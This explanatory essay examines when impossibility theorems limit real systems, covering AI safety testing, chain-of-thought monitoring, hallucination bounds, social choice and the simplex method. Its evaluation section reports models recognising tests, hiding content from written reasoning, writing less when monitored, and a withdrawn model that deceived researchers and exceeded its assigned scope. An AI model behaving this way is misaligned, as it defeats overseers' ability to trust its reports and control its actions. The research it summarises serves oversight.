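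The outputs-only assumption is more realistic for some testers than for others. Developers can study the weights, the training data and records of use, but outsiders often can't, which is partly why Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work without internal access. An outside institute that can only send prompts is in much the same position as the fourth team.

### Written reasoning as evidence

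Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it is much easier than interpreting a model's internal activity. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read this reasoning work better in practical settings than monitors that see only a model's actions.

In the theorem's terms, however, written reasoning is more output. If a harmful system wrote the same innocent reasoning as a safe one in every test, the reasoning would not help to tell them apart. Written reasoning is useful as evidence only because models have had to write out their work to solve hard problems and have been bad at controlling what they write.

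Both limitations are becoming weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that when AISI tested leading models before release, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One measurement used mathematics problems that the models had to solve without writing out any steps, which matters because a monitor can't read steps that a model doesn't write. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems were, and mathematics may differ from planning something harmful, but the increase is large.

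AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' difficulty with this as reassuring. In AISI's tests, recent models did it better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the results don't show how often models do this without being told to in real use. But OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so what a model writes can depend on whether it expects to be monitored.

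Written reasoning will probably keep getting harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training increase models' control over what they do write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the study concludes that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. The study comes from a company that has relied on such monitoring in its own safety arguments.

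AISI still considers monitoring a model's written reasoning useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. But an innocent-looking record now proves less than it did. It rules out many complicated plans if a model can do six minutes' worth of work unseen, but fewer if the model can do 40 minutes' worth.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October because of what it found in internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed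 within its permitted scope and the other whether it reported honestly on what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This is consistent with the theorem, even though tests of behaviour caught a deceptive model. The theorem is about pairs of systems that give the same outputs in every test. GPT-6.1 Astra gave outputs that a safe model would not have given, so it could not form such a pair with any safe model. Because the theorem limits only what a pass can prove, a failed test can still prove that a fault exists, just as a record of a program opening the safe proves that it broke the rule.

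The case does show that a deceptive model isn't necessarily good at hiding its deception from testers. Recognising a test well enough to behave perfectly in it is much harder than deceiving someone about a task, and there is other evidence that models often can't do it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) judges that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. In recent incidents, they left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer logs. Rein warns that such records will be useful against an adversarial system only if it can't tamper with them.

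How much a pass should reassure us therefore depends on what share of faulty models would fail the test. Suppose that one in ten new models has a serious fault, and that safe models always pass. If the tests catch 80% of the faulty models, a pass lowers the chance that a model has the fault from 10% to about 2%. If half of the models that would have been caught can recognise the tests and hide the fault, the tests catch only 40%, and the chance after a pass is about 6%. If every faulty model can hide the fault, the chance after a pass is still 10%.

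The cancelled release is evidence against the last of these possibilities, but one case isn't enough to establish whether the true share is closer to 80% or 40%. Nobody can calculate that share from the caught models alone, because the calculation also requires knowing how many faulty models passed. Exercises like the one by Marks and colleagues can help, since the organisers know which fault they planted and can count how often testers find it. The estimate will be too optimistic if faults that arise by accident are harder to find than planted ones.

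If a developer retrains a model until it passes a test it had failed, the training may have removed the fault or may have taught the model to avoid it only in situations that resemble the test. The model could pass in either case. New tests that weren't used in the retraining would be better evidence, as would checking whether the internal activity behind the fault has changed.

Passing a test supports a claim about behaviour in that test, and is evidence against a serious fault to the extent that a faulty model would have failed. To extend the claim to real use, a developer needs evidence that the model couldn't recognise the tests or that recognising them wouldn't have changed its behaviour. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of recognition alongside safety test results, which would at least help readers judge how far to trust a pass. When recognition is high, passing more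 similar tests adds little evidence, and the developer would do better to study the model's internals, its training data and its behaviour in use.

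## Proofs that language models must state falsehoods

Some researchers have argued that mathematics guarantees that language models will sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements. People who call this fault incurable tend to conflate two theorems. One, from computability theory, applies to every possible model but doesn't establish how often any of them is wrong. The other is statistical and does establish a rate, but only for models that closely imitate their training text.

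### A truth chosen to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat both a language model and the truth as computable functions from prompts to answers. The model hallucinates wherever the two functions differ. Xu et al. prove that every model hallucinates for at least one possible truth function.

For a single model, the proof defines the correct answer to each prompt as something other than the model's answer. A computer can work out these correct answers by running the model and changing its output, so they are a permissible truth, and the model is wrong on every prompt. For a list of models, the proof numbers the models and the prompts, then makes the correct answer to prompt 1 differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to prompt 2 differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the list is then wrong on at least one prompt under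 the same truth. This method is called diagonalization, and it is also used to construct the program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts.

The proof takes the models as given and then constructs a ground truth that contradicts them, so it doesn't identify any fact about our world that a model must get wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate too, because the proof's formal world is part of the real one. There are some fixed problems on which every model must make errors. For example, any model that always answers yes or no will be wrong about whether some programs halt, but few users ask about that. The proof's definition of hallucination is also very strict, because it counts any answer that differs from the correct one, including "I don't know".

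*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need outside help, such as human supervision or a system that looks up documents. Both are sensible precautions, but the theorem is a poor argument for document lookup. A model with a fixed database attached is still a computable function, so the theorem applies to it too.

### Why a good imitator makes things up

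Kalai and Vempala proved the statistical theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. It covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch.

The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated. As with risk scores, this means that its probabilities match real frequencies, but here each probability is the chance that the model generates a given statement, in any wording. If the model generates each statement in a group with probability z, then on average each should also make up a share z of real text. Calibration in this sense depends on how often people write a statement, not on how sure the model is that it's true.

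Suppose a shop has issued a million valid voucher codes out of a trillion possible ones. The training text consists of ten true sentences, each naming one valid code:

| Code | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times mentioned | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can estimate how often a new sentence will name a code that isn't in the table by removing one of the ten sentences at random and checking whether its code appears in the other nine. It doesn't if the removed sentence was about C, D, E or F, which happens 40% of the time. In general, the share of new sentences that state an unseen fact is close to the share of training sentences whose fact appears exactly once. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

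A calibrated model must therefore name unseen codes at least about 40% of the time, because real text does. But the ten sentences give no clue about which other codes are valid, and only about one in a million of them is valid. Nearly all the unseen codes it names will be invalid, so it hallucinates about 40% of the time.

The model could avoid this by repeating only A to F. It would then never be wrong, but it would name those six codes 100% of the time, while real text names them only 60% of the time. Its calibration would be off by 40 points. Kalai and Vempala's bound captures this exchange:

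> hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − corrections.

With ten sentences, the corrections exceed 100% and the bound proves nothing. With a million sentences in the same proportions, the corrections total about 0.7 percentage points at 99% confidence, so a calibrated model would hallucinate at least 39% of the time. This assumes that no unseen code is much more likely to come up than another. Without that assumption, the correction grows with the amount of training text. By the formula in *Innovation* (2026), the bound in this example would prove nothing once the text reached about a million sentences.

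Calibration alone doesn't force errors. A model that matched real text exactly would be calibrated and always right, but no learning algorithm can find that model from its training sentences.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. They also find none for it to invent books and articles, because references to real ones usually appear many times in the training data. They mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting legal research with made-up cases. If court decisions are cited as widely as articles are, the theorem doesn't explain the made-up cases either.

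### Permission to say "I don't know"

The most important idealization in practice is that the model must answer. Every sentence in the voucher example names a code, so a model that imitates those sentences has to name one too.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to models that answer questions and counted "I don't know" as a valid response. The bound still holds for base models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The option to abstain doesn't help, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the people who wrote its training text, and people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. To reduce errors, developers have to train the model to abstain more often than those people did, which means giving up calibration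 to the text.

A language model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues' theorem still applies to this program, but only because they count "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues' definition is better for anyone concerned with false statements, because it doesn't count "I don't know" as a hallucination.

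Kalai and colleagues attribute the fact that finished assistants still guess to the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right improves the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, with zero points for "I don't know". If the model has a probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is

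> c − (1−c) · t/(1−t).

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t:

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint, since 0.75/0.25 is 3.)

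Kalai and colleagues argue that tests give models an incentive to guess, but tests may not be the main reason they do. Still, there is evidence that models respond to this kind of incentive in training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. By changing the size of the reward, they could trade accuracy for fewer wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

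### Can more data make the errors negligible?

Another reply is that some errors are unavoidable but do not matter. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that with training data of sufficient quality and quantity, the probability of an error can be as small as we like. This is compatible with the diagonal argument, because even infinitely many prompts can have a tiny total probability. For example, suppose only one prompt in a million exceeds a certain length. Only finitely many prompts are no longer than that, so in principle a big enough model could store the right answer to each.

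This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but it is much weaker for facts that are rare in the training data, because "sufficient" data would have to include nearly every fact that users ask about. If people mention the second most popular fact a quarter as often as the most popular one, the third a ninth as often, and so on, the share of new sentences about unseen facts falls only with the square root of the amount of text. Cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as much text. Some facts, such as what most strangers had for lunch, have never been written down.

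Errors on rare facts are therefore not negligible for a model that must answer. A model that can abstain needs to know much less, since it only has to recognise that it lacks the answer. This seems at least partly feasible, because Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities, its internal activity or its answers to further questions.

### How often current models guess

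Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this directly with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. When it launched the benchmark, the company complained, much as Kalai and colleagues had, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models and their developers to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Each model answers each question once, without tools such as web search, and another AI model grades the answers.

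Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 this rate differed greatly between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. Google had so far released the two Gemini models only to selected users.

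*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer may be a common misconception repeated from the training data rather than a random guess. A model has no particular reason to abstain in that case, so these figures don't necessarily measure how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

The rate also leaves out how much a model knows. A model that answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and gets five of the other ten wrong has a rate of 50%. One that answers only 20 correctly and gets eight of the other 80 wrong has a rate of 10%, although it makes more errors. We can combine the rates with accuracy to see how three of the models would score under different penalties:

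| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Score with penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The scores with a penalty of 1 are the benchmark's own net scores, and the rest are calculated from rounded figures. (GPT-6.2 Astra is missing because Artificial Analysis says only that its accuracy is second to Claude Fable 5.2's.) Opus comes first if errors carry no penalty, Carbon if the penalty is 1 or 3, and Argon if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the instructions, which might also change a model's answers.

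A cautious model may get fewer questions right, because it can decline questions it would have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that, on an older version of the test, Argon got 50% of questions right with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more correct answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones, so their net scores (correct minus wrong) were almost equal. Argon also got five points fewer right than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of that drop may be due to caution rather than ignorance, but the results don't separate the two.

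The rates also depend on the questions. Argon's fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis replaced the question set, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

Developers now have more reason to care about these rates. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main ranking of models to give 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Under these weights, a guess would raise the ranking score of a model with Carbon's results only if it was more than about 58% likely to be right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted from mainstream tests, though they wanted the test instructions to state the threshold.

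Xu and colleagues' theorem applies equally to all four models, so it can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is about 15 times Argon's. Kalai and Vempala's bound could differ between the base models, but it doesn't limit what developers do afterwards, and differences in later training are the more likely explanation. The low rates don't refute either theorem, but Argon's results show that a model can keep false answers rare on hard questions while answering nearly half of them correctly.

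The user loses coverage, since Argon left about half of the questions without a complete answer. Outside the test, a model can often fill some of these gaps by looking up the answer, which Kalai and Vempala also suggest.

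## Which assumptions decide whether a theorem binds

A language model can keep false answers rare if it is allowed to say "I don't know", but no similar option lets a tester conclude much from a few runs without failures. This is because the theorems make different assumptions. The table lists the most important assumption in each of the seven cases.

| Case | Key assumption | Does the real system meet it? | Measured failure | What changed in practice |
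|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections (Arrow) | Voters may hold any combination of rankings | Election law must allow for it, but real preferences are much more alike | One doubtful cycle at the top in 253 surveyed elections | Little, since cycles are so rare |
| Training on human feedback | One score per response has to fit every majority preference | Reward models work this way, but nobody knows how often majorities cycle | No count of cycles; dropping inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm | Mostly proposals, such as Nash learning |
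| Fairness of risk scores | Base rates differ and the measures must match exactly | Base rates often differ, but auditors may accept a tolerance | COMPAS: false positive rates of 45% and 23% | Researchers report several measures, and some audits fix a tolerance |
| Certifying programs (Rice) | One checker must classify every program correctly | No, a checker may refuse safe programs | 72 changes that eBPF developers made only to satisfy the verifier | Engineers restrict programs or check them as they run |
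| Clean test runs (3/n) | Tests are independent and resemble real use | Often not, which makes the limit worse | Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still too few to settle its death rate | Aviation regulators accept evidence about how developers wrote the software |
| Behavioural evaluation | Testers see only outputs | True of many outside testers, but not of developers | Models tell tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89; the effect on behaviour is mostly unmeasured | Developers also study internal activity and written reasoning |
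| Hallucination | The model must answer | True of many base models, but not of assistants | Wrong answers are 4% to 59% of the responses that aren't correct | Artificial Analysis now rewards low rates in its main ranking |

Most of the measured failures don't come from the theorems. Later training probably explains the gap between 4% and 59%, and better methods could prevent many of the eBPF rejections. Fairness and testing are the exceptions. Because base rates differ between groups, COMPAS's error rates must also differ somewhat if its predictive value is equal across them. In testing, n clean runs alone can't show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, however they are analyzed.

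### Relaxing the assumptions

Restricting the domain can remove a limit completely, as single-peaked preferences do for majority voting, but only if the actual voters satisfy the restriction. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated six measures of language models, including accuracy, speed and output length, as voters ranking the models. It found at least one Condorcet cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam. Cycles were easy to find because the search tried every set of three measures and needed only one cycle among any three models. Still, faster models are often less accurate, and no common scale structures the measures' rankings as the left–right scale partly structures voters' preferences. We therefore can't use the rarity of cycles in elections to estimate how often they occur in benchmarks.

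Accepting approximate answers usually weakens a limit by an amount we can calculate. The bounds on fairness tolerances and on clean test runs both work this way.

If a checker may refuse and a model may abstain, both can avoid making false claims. The theorem then limits coverage instead, so the checker rejects some safe programs and the model leaves some questions unanswered. This is often better than allowing errors, because people can see a refusal, whereas a false certificate looks just like a true one.

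Rice's theorem doesn't stop an engineer from verifying one program when they can choose how to write it, as the seL4 proof shows. Developers of neural networks have less choice, because training doesn't produce parts with a clear purpose.

Access to a model's weights formally removes the limits of judging it by its outputs alone, but the difficulty then becomes interpreting what the weights do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out a related problem in training, which is that an objective based only on behaviour can't directly reward a model for saying what it believes. If the grader never errs, rewarding true answers works just as well, because the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be true. But if the grader makes mistakes that the model learns to predict, the model may do better by exploiting them.

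Assuming that tests are independent favours the tester, so the limit is stricter when they aren't, for example when many prompts reword the same question. The voting theorems also understate the difficulty, because they take people's rankings as given. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some ratings may not express preferences at all, and a better voting rule can't fix that.

### The simplex method

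It is harder to say whether a theorem's bad cases are typical. Computer scientists have worked on this question for decades, largely because of the simplex method, which solves linear programs. A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as profit, subject to constraints like limits on labour and materials. The constraints enclose a many-sided solid, and the best value occurs at one of its corners. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until it can't improve any further.

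George Dantzig introduced the simplex method in 1947. In a 1963 textbook quoted in Ziegler's *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?*, he wrote that one might expect it to be inefficient because of "considerable wandering" along the edges. In practice it is fast, and *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of reports that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

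In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed how badly it can do. A version of their example with three variables asks for the largest possible x₃, given that

> 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4, x₂/4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4.

These constraints enclose a slightly squashed cube. One edge connects the lowest corner, (0, 0, 0), to the highest, (0, 0, 1). But if the method always changes the first variable that helps, it visits all eight corners, at heights 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. With d variables it takes 2^d − 1 steps. For 50 variables that is more than 10^15 steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps a second. Researchers later found similar examples for almost every fixed rule for choosing the next edge.

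Others proved that the method is fast on average for random problems, but real problems don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. An adversary picks any problem at all, and then chance adds a little noise to each number in the constraints. If T is the running time, x the adversary's problem, g random noise and σ its size, the smoothed running time is

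> the maximum over x of the average over g of T(x + σg).

This is the worst case when there is no noise and the average case when the noise is overwhelming. A later overview, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compares it to blurring a graph of running times and measuring the highest peak that remains. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the height of this peak grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. Slow problems of the Klee–Minty kind are therefore isolated, and a small random change to one almost always produces a problem that the method solves quickly.

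This explanation is incomplete. Bach and colleagues point out that fewer than 0.1% of the constraint entries in real linear programs are typically non-zero, but the noise makes all of them non-zero. If noise affects only the entries that were already non-zero, the simplex method can still take exponentially many steps on the Klee–Minty example. Real entries also depend on one another. In one well-known problem, changing the entries of a constraint independently by 0.1% made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

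Bach and colleagues instead modelled what the software does. Real solvers accept tiny violations of the constraints and deliberately shift the constraints' bounds by small random amounts. Given these features and some assumptions about how users scale their problems, they proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time on average over the random shifts. Engineers build this randomness into the solver, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the problems themselves contain it.

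In November 2026, OpenAI released a much stronger worst-case result, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners of such a solid. Since it is false, no rule for choosing edges can make the textbook simplex method fast on every problem. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect. The smallest counterexample reportedly has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real solvers don't keep to exact corners.

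The limit also assumes that each step follows an edge. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) proves that short paths always exist if steps may also cut through the solid in certain directions, though a short path still has to be found. The limit doesn't apply to linear programming itself, which other methods have solved in polynomial time since 1979. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI has now also found an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data have.

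### Adding noise to votes

Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, applied the same idea to Condorcet cycles. An adversary picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and each ballot is then drawn independently. If no mixture of the permitted distributions has a majority cycle, where a tie may count as a win for either side, the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. If some mixture does, the adversary can keep the probability above some fixed level in arbitrarily large electorates.

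For example, suppose that each voter submits a completely random ranking of three options 10% of the time and otherwise votes as follows:

| Voters' usual rankings | Expected majorities | Chance of a cycle in a very large electorate |
|---|---|---|
| All ABC | A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 95% | Practically zero |
| Half ABC, half CBA | Every contest is tied | About 7% |
| A third each ABC, BCA and CAB | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 65% | Practically certain |

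The middle case requires a nearly even split between the two camps. If they split 51 to 49 in an electorate of a million, cycles practically disappear. In the last case, a larger electorate makes the cycle more certain, because the cycle comes from a real conflict between three camps. Noise alone therefore can't explain why national elections have so few cycles. Real electorates also contain camps, but in the surveys their sizes and preferences rarely combine to produce a cycle.

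Xia's theorem also keeps the number of options fixed while the number of voters grows. Liu and colleagues proved that cycles among responses become nearly certain when the number of voters is fixed and the number of responses grows, so the two results don't conflict. A developer with three raters and many similar responses is closer to Liu and colleagues' setting.

Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, explain more generally when noise helps. All possible sets of ballots can be pictured as a map, with a mark wherever a voting rule breaks some requirement. A little noise will almost always move an election off the marks if they lie only along thin boundaries, such as near-ties, but an election in the middle of a fully marked region will stay there. For the rules they studied, Arrow's independence condition fails over whole regions, while opportunities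 for a small group to change the result lie near boundaries. Burlington was not a near-tie, so changing a few ballots at random would not have prevented the failure.

Flanigan and colleagues also found that noise makes Arrow's theorem false with high probability, but only for a trivial reason: how Arrow defines a dictator. A rule could copy one voter's ranking for every set of ballots except a single, very improbable one. That voter would not be a dictator in Arrow's sense, and the rule would almost always meet the other requirements, but nobody would want to use it. Even where noise does help, the number of voters needed under some rules grows exponentially with the number of candidates when voters seldom change their minds drastically.

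### When someone looks for the bad case

Smoothed analysis assumes that an adversary chooses an input, which is then randomly perturbed, and that the adversary can't respond to the result. This is reasonable for linear programs, since hardly anyone wants to slow down their own solver. But a person attacking a chatbot can see how each attempt turned out and try again. If each random variation of a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, someone who tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

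Legislatures offer a similar opportunity to whoever sets the agenda. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied voters who each want policy to be as close as possible to their own ideal point, where policies differ in two or more dimensions. If no policy beats all others, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Dividing money shows how this works. Suppose three members share $100 million between their districts, and each votes for whichever of two proposals gives their own district more:

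| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2 and 3 |
| Second | 49 | 51 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Third | 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 3 |

If member 1 sets the agenda, they can go from a third of the money to nearly all of it in three votes. Members who looked ahead would refuse the first offer, and real legislatures restrict who may propose what and when. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued in 1981 that such rules account for much of the stability that McKelvey's theorem leaves unexplained. But surveys about a handful of national parties can't show that an agenda-setter would fail, because an agenda-setter can keep writing new options until a majority accepts one.

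Voters can also create bad cases by misreporting what they want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings, at least three options can win, and no voter is a dictator, then some voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. The Borda count is easy to manipulate. When three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, A wins by eight points to seven. If the two pretend that A is their last choice, B wins by seven to six.

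Noise offers less protection once voters coordinate. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) shows that, under the least favourable distribution of votes, any voting rule has a probability of at least the order of B/√n of either passing over a Condorcet winner or letting a group of up to B of the n voters gain by lying, where B is at most √n. This lower bound shrinks as the electorate grows if B is one, but not if B is √n, which is only 1,000 people in an electorate of a million. Even in the single-voter case, rare failures can be expensive. If a failure leads to a new election, whose cost is proportional to n, the expected cost still grows with √n.

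Reward models can rank responses by Borda count, so raters could use the same trick. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show that a single dishonest rater can make a model trained with one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about.

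Preventing raters from gaining by lying can also lead to responses they value less on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, a method that does this can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average value. For example, suppose each of ten raters has a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to all ten. Choosing one rater's favourite, even if that rater is picked at random, gives an average value of 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.9.

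As with Arrow's theorem, a restricted domain helps. If training can adjust each feature of a model's behaviour independently, the method from Kleine Buening and colleagues can estimate every rater's preferences and use the median for each feature. A rater above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. Because the estimates are uncertain, some incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each rater labels more comparisons.

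*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) suggests another approach, in which people vote separately on each choice between two outputs. They gain nothing by lying if each person's overall welfare is just the sum of the effects of those choices. Because the votes record only which output each person prefers, nobody can exaggerate, but a lukewarm majority can again outvote a minority that cares a great deal. *The Alignment Game* (2025) has a similar result for a two-party model, in which lying never helps either party but fairness, equal influence and coverage are incompatible.

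These theorems show what raters could gain by lying, not how often they lie. Paid raters may not care enough to lie, but an organised group that rates a public chatbot through thousands of accounts might.

Training can also unintentionally select for rare cases. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved top score to one response in 1,000, and a developer correctly measures this 0.1% error rate on ordinary responses. If the system generates 1,000 independent responses to each prompt and delivers the highest-scoring one, users will get a response with an undeserved score about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring responses more frequent. The developer would have to measure the error rate again on the selected responses.

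## How critics and defenders should argue

When people disagree about whether a theorem limits a real system, one side often repeats that the result is proved, while the other repeats that it covers only the worst case. Physicists had this kind of dispute over a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann. Most accepted its conclusion for about thirty years, although the problem lay in a single premise.

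### Von Neumann's proof and Bell's

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Some physicists hoped to find hidden variables, meaning further facts about each particle that would determine every result in advance. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that no such facts could underlie quantum mechanics. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, quotes two physicists who still called the proof a "rather decisive answer" in 1963, eleven years after David Bohm had published a working theory with hidden variables.

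Von Neumann assumed that for any two quantities R and S, the average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together. This is true of ordinary quantum states, but he also required it of hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result, so that each average is a single value.

An electron's spin shows why this is too much to require. In suitable units, measuring spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics also defines the sum of these two quantities, and measuring it along the diagonal always gives √2 or −√2 (about ±1.41). If hidden variables fixed all three values for one electron, and the first two had to add up to the third, the measured sum would have to be −2, 0 or 2 instead.

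However, only the averages over many electrons have to add up. Suppose an experimenter prepares electrons that always give +1 in the first direction. They average 0 in the second, so the sum should average 1. Quantum mechanics predicts that about 85% of them give +1.41 on the diagonal and 15% give −1.41, which averages to 1. Hidden variables could determine which value each electron gives, even though the three values don't add up for any single electron.

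The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out this gap in 1935, but physicists ignored her. John Bell found it independently and published his criticism in 1966. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes the proof's wide acceptance to von Neumann's reputation. Some philosophers still defend him, including Dennis Dieks in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). On their reading, the additivity premise defines what "R + S" means, so it can't be false. Mermin and Schack reply in *Homer nodded* (2018) that another of von Neumann's premises already defines "R + S", so additivity is a real restriction that he could have dropped. Their reply seems right, and it means that a hidden-variable theory can violate additivity without contradicting any prediction of quantum mechanics.

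Bell also proved a theorem of his own, which has lasted much better. In a common later version, two distant experimenters each choose between two measurements with results of +1 or −1. Call the results A₁ and A₂ on one side and B₁ and B₂ on the other. If hidden variables fix all four, and neither experimenter's choice affects the other side, then

> A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

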